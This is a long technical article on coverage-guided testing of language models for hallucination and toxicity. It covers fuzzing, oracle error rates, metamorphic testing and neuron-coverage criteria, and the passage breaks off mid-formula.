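# Coverage-guided testing of language models for hallucination and toxicity before release

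## Coverage in software testing and in language models

Coverage-guided testing finds faults in software automatically. A tool starts from a few example inputs, alters them at random, runs the program on each altered copy, and keeps the copies that make the program do something new. It also measures coverage, the fraction of the program that the tests have exercised. Programmers have used the method for more than a decade to find crashes and security holes. More recently, researchers have adapted it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to find hallucinations (fluent but false statements) and toxic text (such as insults and threats) before release.

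Coverage-guided testing of language models is difficult mostly because coverage is hard to define for them. In an ordinary program, a tool can list the lines and branches and record which ones the tests have run. A language model has no obvious equivalent, and the measures researchers have proposed capture quite different things. It is even harder to tell whether a high score on any of these measures means that testers have done enough.

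### Code coverage

A test suite is the set of inputs on which a tester runs a program. For a language model, these inputs are prompts. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a reference guide for software engineers, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases chosen from a domain that is usually infinite. Because the tester leaves out nearly all possible cases, they want a way to judge how good the selection is. The number of bugs found is not enough, since a suite that finds none might be thorough or useless. Code coverage provides indirect evidence by measuring which parts of the program ran during the tests.

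The two most common measures are statement coverage and branch coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests exercise. For example, suppose a program performs an extra step if a condition holds, then continues either way. One test in which the condition holds executes every statement, but full branch coverage also requires a test in which the program skips the step.

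*Code Coverage*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, works through a small function that decodes text from web addresses. The function turns each plus sign into a space, turns a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits into the character with that code, and leaves all other characters unchanged. If the only test input is "a+b", six lines never run, all of them in the part that handles percent signs, so a tester can see that the next input should include a percent sign. Four short inputs ("+", "%20", "abc" and the malformed "%?a") are enough to run every statement.

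All four tests pass, and the function still has a serious bug. After every percent sign it reads two more characters without checking that they exist, so the input "100%" crashes it. The faulty line had already run, on "%20", where the two characters were present. Coverage records that a line ran and is blind to the values it ran on, and according to The Fuzzing Book none of the commonly discussed coverage criteria would have exposed this bug. Random strings expose it quickly. (They also reach full statement coverage of this function after 40 to 60 inputs on average, so the crash and the coverage come from the same cheap source.)

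Coverage also does not measure whether outputs are correct. A function can run every one of its lines and still return the wrong answer each time. To detect this, the tester needs an oracle, which is anything that decides whether an output is a failure.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated or mutated inputs. Its best-known tool, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), first appeared in November 2013. According to *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* in The Fuzzing Book, AFL was the first to show that vulnerabilities in real, security-critical programs could be found automatically at large scale. Its descendant AFL++ works the same way.

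The user supplies starting inputs, called seeds, and the tool puts them in a queue. According to AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the tool takes the next input from the queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and then mutates it repeatedly. It flips bits, adds small integers, deletes or duplicates blocks, and splices two inputs together. It runs the program on every mutant. If a mutant causes a transition in the program that no earlier input had caused, the tool adds it to the queue and later mutates it too. The tool saves inputs that crash the program in one folder and inputs that make it hang in another.

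AFL's feedback is more detailed than a list of the lines that ran. It records each move from one point in the program to the next as a pair. If an earlier run went through A, B, C, D, E, a run through A, B, D, C, E visits the same points but contains the new pairs BD, DC and CE, so AFL keeps that input. AFL also keeps a rough count of how often each pair occurred. It deliberately does not compare whole paths, because the number of distinct paths through a real program is practically unlimited. It therefore discards an input that takes a new path if that path contains only familiar pairs with familiar counts.

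AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz* compares blind mutation with coverage-guided fuzzing on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. Its maintainers mark the document as outdated, but it still explains the design best. Every run began from a dummy text file. Blind mutation, given about as many executions as the guided runs, reached 265 transitions and produced the first four bytes of a valid edit file. AFL's full method reached 2,597 transitions and built a valid edit file with four separate parts, without being given the format. Each small step towards valid syntax reached a little new code, so AFL saved that input in its queue.

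The results were less encouraging in a companion experiment, which started from a valid edit file with random mutations switched off. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 transitions and found no crashes. Guidance by transitions alone reached 1,734 and also found none, while the full method reached 2,040 and found one. One crash is weak evidence, but the results show that a tool can gain considerable coverage without finding more failures.

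Coverage-guided testing is practical for ordinary programs because they run fast and the operating system reports their crashes, which gives testers an oracle without extra work. The recommended speed for AFL++ is more than 500 executions per second, and a job may run for days or weeks.

### How a language model writes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token, in the context of the text before it, as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden states pass through a series of layers, each of which updates them.

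Attention heads and neurons revise the state for each token. An attention head brings in information from other tokens, so the state for "she" can include information from the name three sentences back. A neuron is much simpler. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, and outputs a single number, its activation. A neuron with a high activation strongly affects later computation, while one with an activation of zero contributes nothing.

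After the last layer, the model converts the newest hidden state into a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software then picks a token, usually by drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one.

The entropy of the probabilities measures how undecided the model is at that step. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

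$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2, the entropy is about 0.72 bits.

A language model repeats this process for each token it writes, so a two-hundred-token answer yields two hundred activations for every neuron, where an image classifier would yield one. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024), a set of coverage criteria for language models, accounts for this by counting a unit as exercised if it meets the relevant condition at any token of the answer. The units are attention heads, neurons and ranges of entropy.

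### Why code coverage fails for a language model

The code that runs a transformer is mostly a loop of matrix multiplications. The same lines run whether the prompt asks for a soup recipe or a drug's side effects, because the differences between the answers come from the weights learned in training. One prompt therefore runs nearly all of the code, and further prompts add little to code coverage.

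Researchers found code coverage uninformative for neural networks well before chatbots. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. For most of them, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. With ten inputs, code coverage was 100% for all fifteen, while the share of neurons whose activation had passed a set threshold ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. The paper concludes that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how comprehensive the tests are. The results show that code coverage is a poor measure, since a few inputs are enough to maximize it, but they don't show that neuron coverage is a useful one. Neuron coverage is harder to maximize, but the neurons it counts may have little to do with where the failures are.

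A false answer does not crash the program. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia produces a grammatical sentence and finishes normally, so the operating system reports no error. AFL can detect failures automatically from crashes, but a tester looking for false answers needs a reference answer, a classifier, a judge model or a person instead.

Random sampling can also hide failures. In the invented example, the same prompt gives a false answer on one run in five. A tester who tries it once will probably record a pass, and one who tries it ten times still has about an 11% chance of seeing only correct answers (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). The prompt can therefore count as covered while the failure goes undetected. SWEBOK notes that the input alone may not be enough to specify a test for a nondeterministic system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and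 Roychoudhury, 2026) describes the same problem in agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A test may pass on one run and fail on the next even though nobody has changed the system, and the developer cannot easily tell whether the failure is a real defect or an accident of sampling.

The same randomness disturbs the feedback that guides a fuzzer. AFL++ measures stability, the extent to which identical inputs produce identical traces. Most programs score 100%. When the score drops far enough, the tool has difficulty distinguishing the effect of a mutation from random variation. A language model that samples its tokens is unstable in this sense by design, because rerunning the same prompt may produce different text, and therefore different activations from the first differing token onwards.

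### What coverage might be a fraction of

If coverage of a language model can't be measured against lines of code, it needs another denominator. The three candidates roughly follow a division software engineers drew long ago. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the field, sorts testing criteria by whether the requirements come from the program itself, the specification of what it should do, or the way people will use it.

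A language model's network corresponds to a program's code, so coverage can be measured as the fraction of the network's internal units that the tests exercise. This is the closest measure to code coverage, and it requires access to the model's activations. Its weakness is that a neuron, unlike most lines of code, may not have a purpose that a person can identify.

Coverage can also be the fraction of listed classes of prompts or outputs that a test suite has reached. A tester writes the list, which might include medical questions, questions about dates, requests for jokes about a religion, and outputs that threaten the reader. This list serves as a specification, and coverage is measured against it as software coverage is measured against code. The tester doesn't need access to the network's internals, and anyone can understand the result, but the score depends on the quality of the list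 and can't reveal a gap for a kind of failure that nobody listed.

Coverage can also be defined as the probability that the next prompt from a real user belongs to a type that the tests already include. Zhu and colleagues note that few explicit criteria take this form, though the idea underlies the old practice of testing a program on inputs drawn at random from its expected use. This definition is the closest to what a developer wants to know before releasing a model, but it depends on knowing what users will send, which the developer of a new product can only estimate.

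These fractions can differ widely. If the fifty rarest topics on a list of a hundred together make up 1% of what users ask, a test suite that includes only those fifty covers half the topics but only 1% of the use. Coverage of the network can differ just as widely from coverage of topics. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues started from 100 questions in a single category of TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that tempt models into common misconceptions, and mutated them into 1,000 prompts for the model LLaMA2-7B. Those prompts pushed 91% of the neurons past the chosen threshold on at least one token. Someone who saw only that figure could easily think the suite was broad, although every prompt came from one kind of question. Seeds from all the categories raised the figure to 99.6%. Neuron coverage also depends on the counting rule. A stricter rule, which counts only the most active neurons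 in each layer, gave 19% for the single category and 32% for all of them.

### Coverage and adequacy

Coverage describes what a test suite has exercised. Adequacy is whether the suite is good enough to support a decision, such as whether to release. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the software literature often uses "adequacy" for both.

Zhu and colleagues give the formal version. An adequacy criterion can be a measurement, a function $M$ that takes a program $p$, a specification $s$ and a test set $t$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. Or it can be a stopping rule, which returns only true or false. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once someone picks a threshold $r$ and declares the tests adequate whenever

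$$M(p,s,t) \ge r.$$

The definition of $M$ does not determine $r$, so choosing $r$ takes judgement. A developer who stops at 90% coverage needs a reason other than the coverage figure to think that 90% is enough.

In the 1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart hoped to find criteria strong enough that any program passing an adequate test would be free of errors. This required that a program pass either all the test sets meeting the criterion or none of them, and that for every error, at least one of those test sets be able to reveal it. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion can satisfy both requirements, and they settled for approximations. Zhu and colleagues recall Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence", and they concede that the exact relationship between any given criterion and the reliability of software that passes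 it remains unclear.

Working testers have mostly accepted this. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* presents coverage as an answer to the question "have we tested enough", but adds that in practice people use it to find tests they have not yet written. This use is much weaker but defensible, because an unexecuted line is a definite gap in testing, regardless of what executing the other lines shows. Systems built on language models lack even such conventions. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard of adequacy for testing agents, and describe practitioners who rely on judgements made project by project.

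Developers mostly publish failure rates from their testing before release, usually in a system card, a document on a new model's safety tests. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports how often the model avoided output that company policy disallows. It chose the test conversations because existing models had handled them poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI does estimate a rate for ordinary traffic, based on the observed distribution of conversations with an earlier model. It expects 99.9534% of outputs not to violate its harassment policy, even without the safeguards that operate outside the model, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. OpenAI also ran this kind of evaluation for deceptive behaviour, which overlaps only partly with hallucination, since an output can be false without being deceptive.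 The model's settings matter as well. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings to reflect the vast majority of usage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an added note about tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). In it, OpenAI makes a point close to Dijkstra's, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

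## Hallucination and toxicity as test failures

A crash is a fault in almost any program, but a tester can recognize a false or toxic output only by comparing it with a standard, such as a set of facts or a policy on what the model may write. Testers who choose different standards can report quite different failure rates for the same outputs.

### What counts as a hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show how unsettled the term "hallucination" is with an example in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

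Liu and colleagues ask the tester to settle such cases in advance. The tester chooses a reference world (the facts that count as true), states how much of it the model can see, and sets a conflict policy for when two sources disagree. The tester then splits the output $y$ into its separate claims, $C(y)$, and gives each claim $c$ a value $T(x,c)$ of true, false or unknown, where $x$ is the prompt. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

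$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{such that}\ T(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature contradicts real-world facts, since Jon Fosse won it. A summary in which a company beats analysts' expectations contradicts its source if the article reported a shortfall. An answer can meet one of these standards and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

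A claim can also lack support without being false. Summarization researchers have traditionally counted any unsupported passage as a hallucination, even if it is true. Liu and colleagues classify a claim as unknown if the reference world doesn't determine whether it is true, and they don't count unknown claims as hallucinations. A tester who counts every unsupported sentence will therefore usually report more failures than one who counts only false sentences. Both choices are reasonable (a hospital might well want a source for every sentence of a summary), but the resulting rates aren't comparable.

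*HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, separates hallucination from factual error. Under its definition, an answer that matches the training data but has since become outdated is not a hallucination, though it is still a failure for a tester who wants to find false outputs before release.

### What counts as toxic

Much of the research on toxicity uses the definition behind Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Under that definition, a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective scores each text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually treat a score above 0.5 as toxic, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

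This definition is based on a reader's likely reaction, so what counts as toxic depends on who is reading and where. Other definitions are written for particular settings, such as one for multiplayer games that exempts a "damn!" not aimed at another player. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) compares several definitions as instructions for language models that label comments. When labeling general toxicity, models given a narrow definition, such as one for hate speech, flagged too few comments, and models given a broad one flagged too many.

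Quotation is a hard case for any of these definitions. Someone who repeats a hateful sentence to rebut it mentions the sentence without endorsing it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models often missed this distinction and flagged the rebuttals as hate speech or misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Some written policies address quotation directly, such as the one given to judge models in *Jagged Judges* (2026), which exempts academic discussion and direct quotes for analysis.

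Fiction raises a similar problem. A threatening letter may suit a villain in a novel but be a threat when addressed to a real neighbour, so the tester can't judge it by its words alone and needs the prompt and a rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, has such rules. As summarized in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it allows sensitive material such as erotica and gore only in appropriate contexts, but lets the model transform such material when a user supplies it.

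Even members of the targeted group disagree about reclaimed slurs. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities to judge 100 texts for each of three slurs that some members use among themselves. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and they came through AI research networks, so the figures are weak evidence about the communities as a whole. The results still show that recruiting annotators from the right group does not guarantee consistent judgments. Perspective's scores also matched the annotators' judgments poorly.

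### How oracles err

In software testing, the oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* why this problem is severe for language models. Failures can be so rare that testers need millions of inputs, far more than people can label, and many prompts have several acceptable answers. Automated oracles avoid most of the manual labelling, but each introduces its own errors.

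A reference answer works well when the question has one short answer, though even then the comparison can go wrong. An oracle that fails any reply containing the word "Sydney" would reject the correct reply "Canberra, not Sydney". The reference can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people re-examine cases in which a GPT or Gemini model disagreed with the human label on whether a summary contained a hallucination. With the revised labels, Gemini's measured accuracy on one collection rose by 8.5 percentage points, to 96.2%, so some of the apparent model errors were label errors. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so any mistake that the label shared with both models went uncorrected.

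Fact checks against a knowledge base can supply many more reference answers. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) describes FactChecker, which turns database entries into questions with expected answers. Outdated or mistaken entries make the expected answers wrong. If a check treats claims as false because they are missing from the database, it also flags true claims that nobody has added.

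Toxicity classifiers are fast, but a score reflects the definition the classifier learned. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) includes some of the largest disagreements between Perspective and Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. One model-written passage about buying marijuana seeds scored 0.93 on Llama Guard and 0.08 on Perspective. Both scores make sense because the passage promotes a drug in polite language, but a tester has to know whether they are counting unsafe content or impolite language. A classifier can also be discontinued. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop operating after December 31, 2026, and developers who used it will then be unable to score new models on the same scale as earlier ones.

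Many testers now use a judge model, a language model that labels each output as a pass or a failure. Judges do best on short factual answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. The judge matched the human labels 95.3% of the time and missed 0.46% of the incorrect answers. It also marked 8.5% of the correct answers wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. Agreement also depends on the type of verdict. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini judge matched the human labels on all 200 answers when it only had to separate refusals from hallucinations, but 85.8% of the time when it had to choose among finer labels.

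Judges are less accurate on longer or more specialized material, and their performance on trivia evidently doesn't predict their performance on therapeutic advice. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports that a judge checking agents on industrial tasks caught 92.2% of the hallucinations people had found, but about one in five of its alarms was false. The results were much worse for mental-health chatbots, where *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) finds that GPT judges missed 90.7% of hallucinations.

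Safety judges often classify a reply by its topic and overlook what it says about that topic. In a check of 500 replies for *SARSteer* (2025), the judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 opened with a refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest an alternative. Wang had seen a similar bias in GPT-4. Of the 100 replies he reviewed on which GPT-4 and ChatGPT disagreed, 88 were safe, and GPT-4 had called 70 of those unsafe.

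Automated judges are less reliable when prompts are designed to provoke harmful replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,442 samples from such tests and finds the judges only slightly better than chance on average. This is a serious problem for automated search, which can easily collect outputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures instead of real failures.

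All these comparisons use human judgments as the standard, but people also disagree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators checked whether sources supported 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. They then labelled separate samples. Three judge models matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims, but GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the other, apparently more lenient, annotator had accepted. A judge's measured error rate therefore depends partly on whose labels the researchers use.

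### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing gets around missing reference answers by comparing a model's outputs with each other. The tester writes a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the outputs to related prompts must relate. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for the prompt $x$, the relation has the form

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation $R_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $R_o$. For example, if two questions are paraphrases, their answers should mean the same thing.

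Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give a factual example with GPT-4o in *LLMORPH*, a paper on their tool for such tests. The original prompt supplies one fact, that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, and asks which geological features glaciers create. It tells the model to use only the supplied text and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. The tool makes a second prompt by inserting random spaces, which should not change the answer. GPT-4o answers "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the altered copy. Because the answers differ, the tool reports a failure.

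"Unknown" was the right answer, because the text gives the place where glaciers form but not what they create. The tool didn't need the right answer, and it couldn't identify which of the two answers was wrong. If GPT-4o had written "cirque" both times, the test would have passed.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied metamorphic testing on a large scale in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations and implemented 36. Most of these require the same answer after a harmless change to the prompt, such as a typo or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require a different answer, for instance after a negation. The researchers ran 561,267 tests, each a group of linked prompts, on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence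 follows from another, rating sentiment and naming the relation between two people or things.

On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, ranging from 0% to 80% across relations. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% real. The false-positive rate was therefore about 38% overall, and it varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

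The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the question too much or too little. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", after which nobody could fairly expect the same answer. Fuzzers that mutate prompts face the same difficulty. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model can correctly answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and software that measures similarity of meaning may treat these answers as contradictory.

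The tests also missed many errors. Cho and colleagues could check this because they had reference answers for the original prompts. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the relation still held, usually because the model was consistently wrong, making a similar mistake on the altered prompt. In another 11% of tests the relation failed although the original answer was correct, so metamorphic tests can find errors that a check of the original answer cannot.

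Cho and colleagues also reran the 99,099 groups that had failed, for a total of ten runs each. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, because 62% of the groups failed in most runs. But the other 38% failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single run is weak evidence about any particular prompt.

Metamorphic relations can also test an oracle. Wang's method for content filters changes a toxic sentence in a way that preserves its meaning, such as disguising the spelling, and checks that the filter still labels it toxic. The method exposed errors in commercial moderation software.

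### Deriving new facts by logic

*Drowzee* (2024) presents a tool that computes the expected answers itself. It takes about 1.6 million facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, each stored as a subject, a relation and an object, and derives new facts using five rules. Negation marks the denial of a known fact as false. Symmetry swaps the two sides of a relation such as "different from". Inversion turns "Murakami was influenced by Richard Brautigan" into "Brautigan influenced Murakami". Transitivity chains facts, so if one place lies in a second and the second in a third, the first lies in the third. Composition combines the other rules into longer inferences.

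Drowzee puts each derived fact into a question template with a known yes-or-no answer. It also asks the model for its reasons, because a model can reach the right answer from invented facts. For example, Llama 2 correctly answered yes when asked whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had served in the same war, but its reasons included the claim that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars. Drowzee counts such a reply as a failure and accepts "I don't know" as a pass.

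To check the reasons, the tool extracts facts from the reply and compares them with the reference facts. It measures how far the two sets overlap, separately for the entities and for the relations between them:

$$S = \frac{|E_{\text{reply}} \cap E_{\text{reference}}|}{|E_{\text{reply}} \cup E_{\text{reference}}|}.$$

A reply fails if either score is below 0.8. All 270 such verdicts checked by hand were correct. From this, the researchers estimate that 99.6% of verdicts are correct, using a standard formula for estimating a probability from an unbroken run of successes (271/272). They also used those 270 cases to choose the 0.8 threshold, so the estimate is probably optimistic.

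Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*, extended the tool to questions about time. One question asks whether the Victorian era came within 40 years, counting from 1800. The era lasted from 1837 to 1901, so the answer is yes for any starting year from 1797 to 1901. Across nine models, all now superseded, the tool flagged 24.7% to 59.8% of replies to the ordinary questions and 16.7% to 39.2% to those about time.

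A valid rule can still produce a wrong expected answer if the starting fact is false. The 2024 paper illustrates negation with the "fact" that Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Bob Dylan won. Under the negation rule, that entry makes "Murakami did not win" count as false, so a model that answered correctly would fail the test.

### False alarms and failure counts

Even a very accurate oracle produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are true failures, with an oracle that catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. The expected number of alarms is

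$$10 \times 0.95 + 9{,}990 \times 0.01 = 9.5 + 99.9 \approx 109.$$

Only about 9% of these alarms are real. Counting every alarm as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. If the developer halved the number of failures, the expected number of alarms would fall only from 109 to 105, a change well within ordinary chance variation.

These assumptions are generous. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.4 Thinking produces about 466 harassment violations per million outputs, less than half the failure rate in the example, and the GPT-5 mini judge wrongly flagged 8.5% of good answers, not 1%. Published precision, the share of alarms that are real, can mislead here because researchers often validate judges on samples with many failures. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports a precision of 0.89 for a judge that detects invented software components, but about a third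 of the 138 responses in the sample were hallucinations. The judge wrongly flagged roughly 5 of the 93 good responses. At the same error rates, 10,000 outputs with 10 failures would yield about 9 real alarms and more than 500 false ones.

A tester can correct the count if they know the oracle's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard estimate of the true failure rate,

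$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $p$ is the share of outputs flagged, $q_1$ the share of failures caught and $q_0$ the share of good outputs passed. With the numbers above it returns 0.1%, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from outputs that people have labelled.

For rare failures, though, the correction is very sensitive to those estimates. If the oracle's true false-alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same 109 alarms would imply about 21 failures, not 10. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 40,000 good outputs, four times the number of outputs in the test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a pass/fail test that allows for judge error, but its experiments use failure thresholds of 1% and above, at least ten times the failure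 rate in this example.

Having people read the 109 alarms is usually more practical. They would remove most of the false ones with little effort and leave the tester with nine or ten failures to investigate. They would not find the failures that the oracle missed. The oracle in this example misses half a failure on average, but one as insensitive as the mental-health judges would miss nine of the ten.

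## Coverage of neurons, attention and uncertainty

Reviewing the alarms can correct a failure count, but it can't reveal anything about outputs that the test suite never provoked. To find out what a suite missed, a tester needs a list of things it could have exercised. The earliest such lists for neural networks were lists of neurons. Researchers developed them for image classifiers and later adapted them to language models, where most of the same difficulties arose.

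### Neuron coverage in image networks

In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues counted a neuron as covered if at least one test pushed its activation above a threshold. If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, $X$ is the test suite, $N$ is the set of neurons and $h$ is the threshold, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(X)=\frac{|\{n\in N : a_n(x)>h \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron. This is apparently a slip, since the surrounding text counts any test.)

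Pei and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a toy network of eight neurons that tells cars from faces. A photograph of a red car activates five of them, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. The network might misclassify a picture with a red nose, such as a clown's, and ordinary test images would never expose the error. Neuron coverage can't detect this gap because both neurons count as covered once separate images have activated them, so activating them together adds no coverage.

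A more practical weakness is that a few inputs can cover nearly every neuron, as *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) points out. One response was to make the units smaller. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, gave each neuron its own scale by running the training data through the network and recording the neuron's lowest and highest activations, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides that range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$ and counts the sections that some test reaches:

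$$\mathrm{KMNC}(X)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{i : a_n(x)\in S^n_i \text{ for some } x\in X\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Boundary coverage counts activations outside the range. Let $U$ be the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\mathrm{low}_n$. Then

$$\mathrm{NBC}(X)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2|N|},\qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(X)=\frac{|U|}{|N|},$$

where SNAC, strong neuron activation coverage, considers only the upper end.

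For example, suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and the tester divides that range into five equal sections. Tests with activations of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five. A further test with an activation of 12 reaches no new section, but it covers the neuron's upper boundary.

Top-k coverage compares neurons with their neighbours instead. If $\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $l$ on input $x$, top-k coverage is the share of neurons that ever belong to such a set:

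$$\mathrm{TKNC}(X)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in X}\bigcup_{l}\mathrm{top}_k(x,l)\right|}{|N|}.$$

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of top neurons across all the layers.

Smaller units prevent early saturation, but they can make the score depend heavily on the number of tests. An image gives each neuron one activation, so it covers at most one section per neuron. With 10,000 sections per neuron, a suite of 5,000 images can't score above 50%. In the image classifier VGG-19, 5,000 photographs covered 13.5% of the sections. The same photographs produced 4,999 different top-k patterns, even with $k=1$. A fuzzer that kept every input with a new pattern would have kept nearly all of them, so the feedback would have been almost useless.

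### Whole layers and causal links

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to treating neurons as separate units at all. Neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together, and one that stays below the threshold can still affect the result. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), therefore measures how widely a whole layer's activations vary over the suite. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is large and positive when the two rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. For a network whose layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons,

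$$\mathrm{NLC}(X)=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\mathrm{cov}(a_i,a_j)|.$$

For a single neuron, NLC is the neuron's variance, because the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. An advantage of NLC is that there is no threshold to choose.

However, NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, give the example of a neuron whose activations on two tests are +10 and −10, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did.

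Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and proposed updating the score only when it would rise, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come before +10 and −10, the variance rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the tester ignores the other two tests. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues found that order could lower the score by up to 10.42%.

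NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or set a level at which to stop. Yuan and colleagues reply that developers should make it as large as they can. This is reasonable advice for a search, and Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could still guide one, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether they have tested enough.

Causal coverage, which appeared at the same 2023 software engineering conference as NLC, counts connections between neurons. The network's wiring supplies a list $E$ of links from one neuron to another. The tester then asks which of these links could be recovered from the activations that the suite produced. If $\hat E$ is the recovered set, coverage is

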